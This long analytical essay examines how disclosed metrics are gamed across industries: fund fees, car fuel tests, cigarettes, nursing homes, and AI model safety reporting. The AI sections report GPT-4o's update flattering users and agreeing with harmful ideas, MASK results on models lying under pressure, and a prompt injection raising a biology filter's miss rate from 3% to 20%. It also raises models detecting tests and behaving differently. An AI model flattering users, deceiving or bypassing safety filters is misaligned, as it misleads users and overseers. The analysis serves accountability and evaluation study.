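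The behavior varied among the ten airlines. At Continental, delays bunched at the threshold only after 1995, when the company began paying all its employees a monthly bonus for doing well in the ranking. Four other airlines introduced such bonuses between 1995 and 2009, but these didn't always have the same effect. Some airlines never seemed to respond to the threshold. A threshold gives firms a reason to aim for it, but we still have to check whether a particular firm did.

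### Zero failures in 300 tests

AI developers can also report a correct zero that hides a real quantity. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 300 harmful test requests, its failure rate in the test is 0%. But a model that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 independent tests without a failure with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual statistical convention, a clean run of 300 therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. For *n* tests, the highest rate *p* still compatible with a clean run comes from solving

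*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, which gives *p ≈ 3/n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the model's true rate is 1%, a million harmful requests will produce about 10,000 dangerous answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

A developer that wanted to report zero failures would run fewer tests. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of no failures in 100 tests, 22% in 300 and less than 1% in 1,000. The developer wouldn't have to change the model, and the zero would be accurate for the tests it ran.

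Rounding can also make a low violation rate look like zero. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on several thousand harmful requests. With two decimal places, any rate below 0.5% appears as 0.00. If the test had 4,000 requests, the model could have answered 19 of them. The company, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, has since started to report these rates more precisely. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 0.93% for general harmful requests, which would have been 0.01 in the old format. It gives 0.00% for child safety but not the number of requests, so a reader can't use the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate could be.

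The rule also covers only requests like those in the test. xAI's cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast reported 0.00 on a set of harmful requests in six languages. While preparing the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI discovered that it had been running only the English ones. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. Grok 4.1 is a newer model, so the languages may not explain the whole difference. xAI misreported the earlier figures by accident and disclosed the error, but they show how a developer could get a correct zero by testing only in English.

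### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

Most AI developers use words rather than numbers to describe the risks they will accept. The *Risk Management Framework* that xAI published in August 2025 sets a numerical condition for deployment, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025).

MASK is a benchmark by Richard Ren and colleagues that measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying is to its advantage, such as defending a company whose product is faulty. The tester then asks what the model believes, without the pressure, and compares the two answers. xAI calculates the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model that dodges the question therefore doesn't count as lying, and neither does one whose stated beliefs change each time.

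Half is a generous limit, which xAI set to address the risk of losing control of an AI system. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. If so, a model could easily meet the limit and be no less likely to cause such harm.

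The table gives the rates that the company has reported since it set the limit.

| Model | Card published | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
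| Grok 4.20 | April 7, 2026 | modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

(SpaceX has since released a newer model, as reported by Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.)

Four of the six rates on the original test fall between 43% and 49%, just inside the limit, which looks like bunching. A simpler explanation for the first, Grok 4's, is that xAI may have set the limit to fit a model it already had. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, so the company probably knew Grok 4's rate when it chose the limit.

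The later rates are evidence that xAI wasn't aiming to stay just inside the limit. Six days after the company set it, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate far above it, and the company released the model anyway. The card explains that the model is for programming and that xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. That is a reasonable argument for a different limit, but the framework makes no exception for such models, and the card doesn't mention the limit.

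xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a cheap way to lower the rate that the company didn't use. Adding a short honesty instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, cut the rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without. xAI left it out of the deployed prompt and merely recommended it to developers who need truthful answers. A company determined to stay inside the limit would have added the instruction, although the model would still have failed without reasoning. As far as we can tell, crossing the line cost xAI nothing, so it had little reason to game it.

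Grok 4.1 came closest to the limit, at 49%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about 3 points in either direction, so this result doesn't show that the model's true rate is below the limit. An independent inspector might have asked for more questions or a wider margin.

The biggest improvements came when xAI changed the test. The Grok 4.20 card describes its version of MASK as modified but doesn't explain how. It compares the model's 27% with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as in Grok 4's original card, so xAI may have compared results from two different versions of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* explains that the new grading no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But the card gives no rate for Grok 4.5 under the old grading, or for an older model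 under the new one, so a reader can't tell how much of the drop from 27% to 0.67% came from a more honest model.

The new grading can't have been a way to pass the limit, because xAI had already removed the limit. The December version of its framework still included it (xAI, 2025), but the version of June 30, 2026, has no number for dishonesty (xAI, 2026). The Grok 4.5 card accordingly treats the rate as something to track at release, with no pass mark.

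The second limit in the 2025 frameworks shows how much room a threshold leaves when the way to measure it isn't specified. xAI required its systems to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but didn't say whether the questions should include an attempt to defeat the safeguards. In tests for the Grok 4.1 card, the filter that screens such questions missed 3% of those about biology, which is within the limit. When the tester added a prompt injection, it missed 20%, four times the limit. Neither figure is exactly the answer rate that the frameworks limit, because the model can still refuse a question that the filter misses.

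### Thresholds of computing power

Laws use thresholds, such as the 10²⁶ training operations in California's SB 53, to decide which AI developers have duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

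A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed the European threshold. For most language models, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 5% more data, it would be just above. This threshold is less decisive than the one for trans fat, because the Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't.

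A developer that stopped at 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations would really have used less computation, but computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Developers can now match the leading models of 2023 with a fraction of the computation, so a new model just below the threshold may be more capable than an old one above it. If many models bunched there, we would learn little about whether the public was safer.

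There is no good public evidence that developers try to stay just below either threshold. The largest developers have little reason to, because they compete to build the most capable models and the paperwork costs little compared with training. A smaller developer that would otherwise end up slightly above 10²⁵ has more reason to. Outsiders can't easily check, because many developers don't publish their training computation, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't distinguish a model at 96% of the threshold from one at 101%. The Commission can ask developers for the figure they enter on the EU's documentation form, and if it collected enough of these figures, it could count how many fall just below the threshold.

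## Moving costs and defects outside the reported field

A firm can often move a cost or defect somewhere the label doesn't cover, which takes less precision than staying just inside a threshold. Investment funds are the clearest example, because a fund manager can pay the same bill in two ways, only one of which raises the reported fee.

### What an expense ratio leaves out

US funds must print a standard fee table in the prospectus, the legal document that describes the fund. The table totals the fund's annual operating expenses as a percentage of the money invested in it, a figure called the expense ratio. The ratio includes the management fee, distribution costs such as advertising, and other expenses such as legal and accounting bills, according to *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees and Expenses*, a bulletin by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It leaves out the fund's costs of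 buying and selling securities, which investors also pay.

Trading costs include the broker's commission, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, and price impact, the effect of a fund's own large orders on the price. Only the commission is an explicit charge, and there is no generally accepted way to measure the rest. Counting the commission alone could penalize a fund for using an expensive broker that gets better prices, so regulators had some reason to leave trading costs out.

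But the gap gives managers somewhere to put other costs. A manager can buy research on companies with cash, or it can pay its broker a higher commission than the trades require and receive the research in return. The industry calls the extra payments soft dollars, and US law allows them for research. Suppose a fund has an expense ratio of 1.00%, including 0.20 points for research, and pays another 0.10% in ordinary commissions:

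| | Research in expenses | Research in commissions | Research in commissions, fee not cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported expense ratio | 1.00% | 0.80% | 1.00% |
| Commissions for trading | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Commissions for research | 0 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Investor's total cost | 1.10% | 1.10% | 1.30% |

An investor with $100,000 in the fund pays $1,100 a year in the first two cases, but the reported fee falls from $1,000 to $800. In the last column, the manager charges the same fee but no longer pays for research out of it, so the investor pays $200 more with no change to the label.

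### Evidence from US funds

Edelen, Evans and Kadlec (2012), in *Disclosure and agency conflict*, found that a dollar spent on research hurt returns significantly more when funds bundled the payment with commissions than when they listed it as an expense. Investors also moved their money differently in response to the two kinds of payment, which supports the idea that they couldn't see the bundled ones as well. Managers may spend less carefully when payments are harder to see, or worse managers may be the ones who choose to bundle.

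*What do Soft-dollars Buy?* (2007), an earlier working paper by the same three economists, found that among otherwise similar funds, the fifth that paid the most in commissions spent 0.57% of their assets on them each year, and the fifth that paid the least spent 0.08%. Funds with unusually high commissions reported lower marketing payments to outside brokers, which suggests that they had moved some marketing costs into commissions. (The SEC banned this use of commissions in 2004.) Administrative costs, which usually come with an invoice and may be harder to hide, showed no such pattern. Investors who looked for commissions in a regulatory filing might not have found their own fund's figure, because managers reported commissions for whole groups of funds, one of which contained 92.

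Soft dollars aren't always wasted. In the working paper, unusually high commissions were associated with lower returns overall, but commissions that appeared to buy research were associated with better returns. *To bundle or not to bundle*, the CFA Institute's summary of a literature review, counts four papers that found that soft dollars lowered fund performance and two that found that they improved it.

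The expense ratio leaves out trading costs as well as research. UC Davis' *Mutual funds have 'invisible' costs* reports on a 2013 study of nearly 1,800 equity funds, in which Edelen, Evans and Kadlec estimated that trading cost the average fund 1.44% of its assets a year, compared with an average expense ratio of 1.19%. An investor who looked only at the expense ratio saw less than half of the 2.63% total. Trading costs also varied more between funds than expense ratios did, so subtracting an average from every fund wouldn't have solved the problem. Funds that spent more on trading had lower returns, so on average they weren't earning the money back through better choices. The data run from 1995 to 2006, and trading has become cheaper since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

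The three economists also built a rough substitute for the missing field from public figures. They multiplied a fund's turnover, the share of its holdings that it trades in a year, by the size of its typical holding relative to that of other funds of the same type. A fund that turns over 50% of its holdings and takes positions three times the usual size scores 150%, while one that turns over 100% but takes positions half the usual size scores 50%. The first fund probably moves prices against itself more, even though it trades less often. Few small investors are likely to do this calculation, but a data firm could do it for them.

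In January 2018 the European Union's MiFID II rules stopped European fund managers from paying for research through commissions. Managers had to charge investors for it openly or pay for it themselves, and nearly all chose to pay. Evans, Gómez and Zambrana (2024), in *MiFID II Research Unbundling*, studied US funds that had a European twin, a fund with the same managers and the same investment style. After the change, commissions at these US funds rose by 0.033% of assets relative to US funds without a twin, an increase equal to 47% of the average. On a $1 billion fund, that is $330,000 a year. The effect didn't appear at funds with Canadian twins or at US funds that had never used soft dollars. This is good evidence that managers moved the cost to US investors, whose label still didn't show it.

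Evans and colleagues also found that the US twins then earned 1.12% a year less than similar US funds, while the European twins earned about 1% more than similar European funds. This result is harder to accept as a measure of the cost of research, because the US twins' shortfall is more than 30 times the increase in commissions. Most of it must have another cause.

### Low factsheets and negative costs in Britain

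The EU had also tried to put trading costs on the label. From January 2018, it required many investment products to have a Key Information Document that included them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then examined how 16 firms calculated these costs and how the costs of 26 products were presented. The FCA's *Review on disclosure of costs by asset managers* describes a product whose standard document listed total charges of about 3% a year, while its factsheet gave only the 1.2% management charge. An investor with £10,000 in the product who read only the factsheet would have expected to pay £120 a year instead of about £300.

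The 1.2% was the correct management charge. The firm had completed the standard document but gave readers a smaller number in a more convenient factsheet. The FCA warned that such factsheets could break a rule against marketing that contradicts the standard document or makes it seem less important. It also found an older type of fund document that omitted trading costs of 4% a year, although the rules required firms to mention these costs if they were likely to affect returns materially.

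Some products reported negative trading costs. Suppose a fund orders 100,000 shares when the market price is £10.00, and the price falls while the broker is buying, so the fund pays £9.98 on average. The EU method compares the price paid with the price when the order arrived, which gives a cost of minus £2,000. If the commission is £500, the total is minus £1,500. The fund calculated this correctly, and the total is negative because the market price happened to fall during the purchase.

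The FCA gave less innocent examples. Some firms applied this method to newly issued shares, which they should have recorded at zero cost. If a fund bought new shares at £2.00 and they started trading at £2.10, the firm could report a "saving" of 10p a share. Other firms overused a levy that funds charge investors who join or leave, to cover the trading they cause. The levy is subtracted from the fund's reported trading costs, so a fund with £50,000 of trading costs that collected £60,000 from the levy would report minus £10,000, although its customers had paid the £60,000. Recording new shares wrongly is misreporting, but setting a levy higher than the costs it is meant to cover looks more like gaming, because the firm changes what it charges to produce a better figure.

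In its *Joint Consultation Paper* (2019), the Investment Association, a trade body for fund managers, blamed the method. It argued that correcting the firms' errors wouldn't help, because the method could produce results that were technically accurate but made no sense to customers. It also argued that if the method could produce negative costs, nobody could trust the positive ones either. The chair of the EU's markets regulator had defended the method and thought negative figures "should be extremely rare", according to Professional Adviser's *'Concrete evidence' needed on PRIIPs 'flaws'*.

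The association had a point about individual funds. A fund that makes a few large trades can get a figure that mostly reflects luck. But a noisy measure can still be right on average, so negative results don't make every positive result worthless. Negative results also don't excuse the errors with new shares, which made costs look lower.

Most of the 16 firms followed the rules for calculating trading costs. Andrew Bailey, then the FCA's chief executive, said that the evidence did not support claims of deliberate non-compliance "in important respects" (Greenwood, 2019, *FCA slams asset managers over post-Mifid hidden charges*). The Investment Association's chief executive restated this as "no evidence", which is a stronger claim.

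### What regulators changed

U.S. regulators kept the expense ratio unchanged but restricted how funds can advertise it. The SEC (2022) had noticed funds calling themselves "zero-expense" when investors would still pay in other ways. The manager might be waiving its fee temporarily, or an affiliated company might be charging the same investors separately. In a statement on the rule, *Simplicity is a Goal Unto Itself*, an SEC commissioner accused such funds of concealing information about hidden or future costs.

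Under the new rule, any fee figures in an advertisement must be consistent with the fund's standard fee table and reasonably current. Funds had 18 months from January 2023 to comply with that part. Under another part, which applied immediately, a statement about fees can be misleading if it omits an explanation. But Sidley's *Investment Funds Update* (2022), a law firm's summary, notes that a fund doesn't have to mention expenses in its advertising at all. If a fund moved research into commissions and then advertised its true 0.80% expense ratio, the figure would match its fee table.

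The SEC dropped a proposal that would have given funds another way to leave costs out of their expense ratios. When a fund invests in other funds, its expense ratio includes its share of their fees. The proposal would have let a fund with less than 10% of its assets in other funds move those fees to a footnote. A fund with 9.9% of its assets in funds charging 1% could have cut its reported ratio by about 0.1 percentage points without saving its investors anything. Some commenters objected that the proposal would make fees less transparent.

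The UK is replacing the EU-derived documents with its own product summary, which firms have been able to use since April 2026 and must use from June 8, 2027. The FCA's *Supporting informed decision making* (2025) keeps the ongoing costs figure as the headline, in both percent and pounds. Firms must also report explicit trading costs, such as commissions, as a separate number. They no longer have to report implicit costs, including the gap between buying and selling prices.

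This will get rid of the negative figures caused by market movements and make the calculation easier for firms. It also leaves out price impact, which Edelen and his colleagues considered the largest part of a fund's trading costs. A fund that pays 0.10% in commissions and loses 0.05% to implicit costs will look more expensive to trade than one that pays no commission and loses 0.20%. The FCA has limited one way of exploiting this by counting a dealer's mark-up on the price as an explicit cost.

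Funds that invest in other funds have a similar gap. Suppose a fund charges 0.50% and puts all its money in funds that charge 0.80%. If those are ordinary open-ended funds, its headline figure is 1.30%. If they are closed-ended funds, whose shares trade on an exchange, the headline figure is 0.50% and the other 0.80% appears elsewhere in the summary. Managers of closed-ended funds argue that these costs affect investors only indirectly, through the share price. The FCA still requires firms to show the costs clearly, so a careful reader can find the total. But testing for the regulator found that people struggle with cost information and value a single headline figure.

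### Food and nursing homes

The manager in the fund example moved a cost that already existed. A label can also lead a firm to change the product in ways that no field records. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that firms will shift work toward whatever the label measures, but the best-known study of food labels found a stranger result.

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required a standard nutrition panel on most packaged food in the United States. *Unintended Nutrition Consequences* (Moorman, Ferraro and Huber, 2012) compared regulated foods with a control group the law didn't cover, using two large samples covering 30 product categories. The nutritional quality of the regulated brands fell relative to the control group, while their taste improved.

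Firms therefore did worse on the qualities the panel reported and better on others. One possible reason is that many buyers expect healthy food to taste worse. Once every brand had to print the same panel, a manufacturer may have had more to gain from adding sugar, salt or fat than from slightly better figures. The panel would have shown the decline, so this wasn't gaming, but it suggests that firms don't always try to improve the figures they report. The study measured the change relative to other foods, so if regulated foods had improved by 2 points and the others by 5, it would count that as a fall of 3. The result is also an average, so it is consistent with the large reductions in trans fat after manufacturers had to list it in 2006.

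Nursing homes fit the theory better. In 2002 the US government began publishing standard quality measures for them, such as the share of residents with pressure sores. The program started in six states before it went nationwide, so researchers could compare homes that already had published scores with homes that didn't yet. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores improved on the reported measures and got worse on unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so it is more likely that they shifted staff time toward the published measures than that they saved money. Lu also found that demand had become sensitive to the published scores, which gave homes a reason to do this.

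But *Does information matter*, another study of the same program, found that the program was generally unrelated to quality or demand. Homes with more competitors improved more than homes with fewer. This makes sense if families can act on a score only when another home is nearby, but it also suggests that the average effect was small. We can be fairly confident that homes can shift work away from unreported care, but much less confident about how much residents lost.

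### Releasing a model without a card

An AI developer can keep a defect off the label by leaving out a test or by not publishing a label at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it the company's most intelligent model, and soon offered it to all Gemini app users. It published no model card for about three weeks. A Google manager told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

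People using the app faced the same model whether or not Google called it experimental, so if the card is there to inform them, it should come out when they get access. Waiting has some merit, because a developer may still be changing an experimental model and a card could be out of date within weeks. But the word "experimental" works like the "zero" in a zero-expense fund. It is accurate in one sense and draws attention away from what the user is getting.

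OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers on April 14, 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. This had some basis in a July 2023 agreement with the White House, in which OpenAI, Google and five other companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, but only on those more powerful than the existing frontier. OpenAI already had more capable reasoning models. When it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it published some safety results for the model on a new web page.

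This reason is flawed because a model can be less capable than another and still behave worse. The security firm SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated tests and found that GPT-4.1 went off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One firm's tests don't prove that GPT-4.1 was less safe overall, but a system card would have given readers something to compare these results with.

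Neither case shows that the company was hiding a bad result. Google may have been slow with its paperwork, and OpenAI may have thought a full card wasn't worth the work. xAI took even longer with Grok 4, which it released on July 9, 2025 and documented on August 20. In all three cases, readers had no card during the first weeks, when journalists and customers were forming their opinions of the model.

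California's SB 53 has made these explanations less useful since January 1, 2026. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and the act makes no exception for experimental releases. It also replaces the company's own judgment of which models are frontier with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. OpenAI hasn't published the number of operations used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the act would have covered it.

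The act leaves one opening for early releases, because giving a model to another company doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer could call a large group of early customers "evaluators" and put off the report. That would be hard to defend for a model with millions of users, but easier for one with 50 corporate partners.

### Models that stay inside the company

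A food company doesn't need a nutrition panel for a recipe that only its own cooks taste, but an AI model can matter before anyone outside the company uses it. Staff may use it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor, and someone might steal it. Anyone who reads only the published cards will also underestimate what the company can do.

In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It said it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. OpenAI didn't publish a system card for the model, and no rule required it to. Developers have reasonable arguments for withholding such reports. An internal model may change every week, and a detailed report could help competitors or attackers.

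Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. It must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials see information that customers don't. Each developer still chooses its own tests.

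In Europe, a developer that follows the code of practice gives regulators a safety report by the time it puts a model on the market. Until then, regulators may have no report, although the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold. Regulators learn from this notice that the model exists, but they would learn much more from test results.

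Reporting at release gives developers a small incentive to keep a troublesome model internal, though the money from selling access is probably a stronger incentive to release it. The incentive to keep it internal grows if the model is mainly valuable for speeding up the company's own research, because the company can then benefit from it without triggering a public report.

### Updates and the cost of a score

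A card that is complete at release can also be wrong a few months later. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024. On April 25, 2025, it updated the model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including harmful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and that its pre-release tests hadn't specifically measured this kind of flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to favorable results from ordinary users.

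OpenAI gained nothing by leaving flattery off the card, so this wasn't gaming. But the company measured users' approval, which encouraged it to release the update, and didn't measure flattery. Lu found a similar pattern in nursing homes. SB 53 now requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it doesn't define the term. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide which versions qualify, so a company that prefers fewer reports can describe a series of changes as minor.

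The last missing quantity is the cost of computing power, which is the most similar to a fund's trading costs. A model can often score higher by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts at each problem and selecting an answer, both of which use more computing power. If a developer reports the score without this cost, a customer may expect the same performance at the normal price.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule. It scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both scores and the difference in computing. It first estimated that the higher score had cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and later raised its estimate to as much as $30,000. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 scored 53% at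 its medium setting in the foundation's tests.

The expensive score was real, and for some purposes it was the right one to report. A government assessing what a well-funded attacker could do with a model should care how it performs with a large budget, but a customer choosing a model for everyday work needs the score at a price they would pay. For that customer, 87.5% without the computing cost is like a fund's expense ratio without the trading costs, except that fund investors have a standard field for at least part of what they pay. The EU's documentation form has no box that connects a benchmark score to the cost of running the model.

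## Tuning the product to the test: cars, cigarettes and AI models

A firm that has to report the result of a fixed test can tune its product to that test in three ways, listed here from mildest to most extreme. It can design the product for the known test conditions, give the tester a special version that customers can't buy, or make the product detect the test and behave differently until it is over. All three count as gaming because the reading is correct in each case.

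### How carmakers prepared for the European fuel test

Until 2017, European fuel consumption ratings came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a treadmill for cars while instruments captured the exhaust. A separate coasting test measured the car's aerodynamics. Outside laboratories ran the tests, but the carmakers paid them.

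The rules left carmakers a lot of room. In *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, an earlier version of their study of gaming, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) list the methods that the press and the industry described. Carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the body, and overinflated the tires or fitted special ones that roll more easily. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the exact speeds in the test. Engine tuning is part of a car's design, but a car with taped seams and no mirrors is already a special version that no dealer sells. US rules were much more explicit about the test car and the procedure.

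To find out how much this mattered, Reynaert and Sallee needed data on cars' fuel use on the road. A Dutch fuel card company gave them records of 66 million visits to filling stations between 2004 and 2015. Drivers typed in their odometer reading each time they paid, so the researchers could divide the fuel bought by the distance driven since the last visit. Many readings were missing or apparently random, and a strict clean-up left 24 million visits by about 267,000 drivers.

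The gap is the extra fuel a car uses on the road, as a percentage of its official rating. A car rated at 4 liters per 100 kilometers that uses 6 on the road has a gap of 50%. The average gap grew from about 12% for the oldest models to almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 liters per 100 kilometers for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models. Consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 liters after 2008.

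The timing suggests that regulation caused most of this. The EU announced binding limits on carbon dioxide emissions in 2007 and began enforcing them in 2012. It used the same test, because a car's emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns. Carmakers that left their cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began taxing cars by their official emissions. Showroom labels had displayed the rating for years before that, while the gap stayed small and fairly stable, so the label alone had not given carmakers enough reason to game the test on this scale.

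Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could make the measured gap too large in every year, but it wouldn't make the gap grow. The gap still grew after the researchers accounted for when people were driving and compared successive versions of the same model, and it grew for all the major brands. Some of the growth may have causes other than gaming, such as the spread of air conditioning, which was switched off during the test. Reynaert and Sallee attribute about 65% of the reported improvement to gaming. Official emissions fell by 17 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer between 2010 and 2014, but on that estimate actual emissions fell by only about 6.

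The gap was smaller for private drivers but followed the same trend. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used fuel records that drivers entered on a German website. The gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to 37% for those registered in 2016. It shrank after a more realistic test began to replace the old one in 2017, but monitors inside the cars still measured a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023.

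### Whether drivers gained from the gaming

Reynaert and Sallee found a large gain for car buyers, who pay lower prices when carmakers game the test. In the 2016 version of their paper, they simulated the 2007 Dutch car market under a rule requiring every carmaker to cut its average emissions by 5%. When carmakers gamed the test instead of complying honestly, buyers lost about €17 per car by choosing the wrong cars but gained about €225 from lower prices, a net gain of roughly €200. Without the rule, gaming made buyers about €25 worse off.

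That gain has to be weighed against the harm from the extra pollution. Suppose a car emits 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer and covers 210,000 kilometers in its life, as Reynaert and Sallee assume for distance. If the test shows a 5% cut that doesn't happen on the road, the car emits about 1.7 tons more over its life than it should. Reynaert and Sallee value the damage at $40 a ton, so the harm is about $67, much less than the buyer's gain. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 a ton, the harm is about $320. On these figures, the harm exceeds the gain once a ton of carbon dioxide does more than about €120 of damage.

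Even that understates the harm, because buyers who believed the false ratings bought more cars, and bigger ones. In the simulation, emissions ended up higher than with no rule at all. Governments that tax cars by their official emissions also collected less money, and a carmaker that stayed honest while all the others gamed lost about 16% of its profits.

The estimate of the buyers' gain is probably too high as well. In the simulation, an honest carmaker could comply only by changing its prices to steer customers toward more efficient cars. A real carmaker can also improve its engines, a cheaper way to comply in the long run, which reduces what buyers save when it cheats.

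Reynaert and Sallee accept that the harm outweighs the buyers' gain if the rule was well designed. If the rule was too strict, gaming could leave society better off, but relaxing the rule could do the same without anyone having to pay for the gaming or choose a car by a false rating. The same conflict could arise with AI. If a developer games a safety test instead of making its model safer, its customers may get a cheaper model sooner, while some of the risk falls on people who never use it.

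### Cigarettes with holes in the filter

A test can also fail because people use the product differently from the way the testing machine does. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission measured the tar in cigarettes with a smoking machine that took one two-second, 35-milliliter puff a minute. Manufacturers made tiny holes in the filter so that each puff drew in air along with the smoke. These holes and other changes to the tobacco, paper and filter lowered the average machine reading for American cigarettes from about 37 milligrams of tar in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s.

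People smoke for the nicotine, and if a cigarette gives them less of it per puff, they take bigger puffs or more of them. They may also cover the filter's ventilation holes with their lips or fingers, which the testing machine never does. If the holes let in enough air to make up half of each puff, the machine's 35-milliliter puff contains 17.5 milliliters of smoke, and its tar reading drops by about half. A smoker who responds by taking 60-milliliter puffs gets 30 milliliters of smoke from each, only 14% less than in an undiluted 35-milliliter puff.

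The US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that the changes in cigarette design had not meaningfully reduced disease among smokers. The label may have done harm, because some people switched to "light" cigarettes when they might otherwise have quit. The Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the test in 2008, and the United States banned the words "light", "mild" and "low" from cigarette packages in 2010. Most of the harm fell on smokers, who got no offsetting benefit like the car buyers' lower prices.

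### The assumed electric share of plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid car has a battery that its owner can charge from a socket, as well as a gasoline or diesel engine. How much fuel it burns depends on how often the owner charges it, which a laboratory can't observe. Regulators therefore assume that drivers cover a certain share of their distance mainly on the battery, and they combine two laboratory measurements:

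*official consumption = s × consumption on battery + (1 − s) × consumption on engine*,

where *s* is the assumed share, which is higher for cars with a longer electric range. Suppose a car burns 7 liters per 100 kilometers on its engine and none on its battery. With an assumed share of 84%, its official consumption is 1.1 liters. With a share of 27%, it is 5.1. Those are the official and measured shares for European plug-in hybrids, according to the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*.

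Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to record the fuel they use on the road. The latest data from the European Environment Agency cover about nine million cars. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figure, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more.

Drivers who rarely plug in explain only part of this. In a policy brief, two German research institutes, Fraunhofer ISI and the Öko-Institut, examined about a million of these cars. Even when the cars were meant to run mainly on the battery, they burned 2.8 liters per 100 kilometers, because the engine seldom switched off completely. They averaged 5.9 liters overall, compared with 7.0 for new cars with only an engine.

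The gap was wider for cars registered in 2024, which emitted 145 grams per kilometer on the road against an official figure of 24, according to Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. The group campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but these numbers come from the fuel monitors in 220,000 cars. The official figure was 4 grams lower than for cars registered a year earlier, while emissions on the road were 7 grams higher.

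T&E's *Still smoking* mainly blames a shift toward heavier, more powerful cars with a longer electric range but weak electric motors. The longer range raises the share of driving assumed to be electric, which lowers the official figure. The road figure improves much less if the engine still starts whenever the driver accelerates hard. Drivers also like a long electric range for its own sake, so we can't infer that carmakers built these cars for the rating, although the rule rewards the longer range whether or not drivers use the battery.

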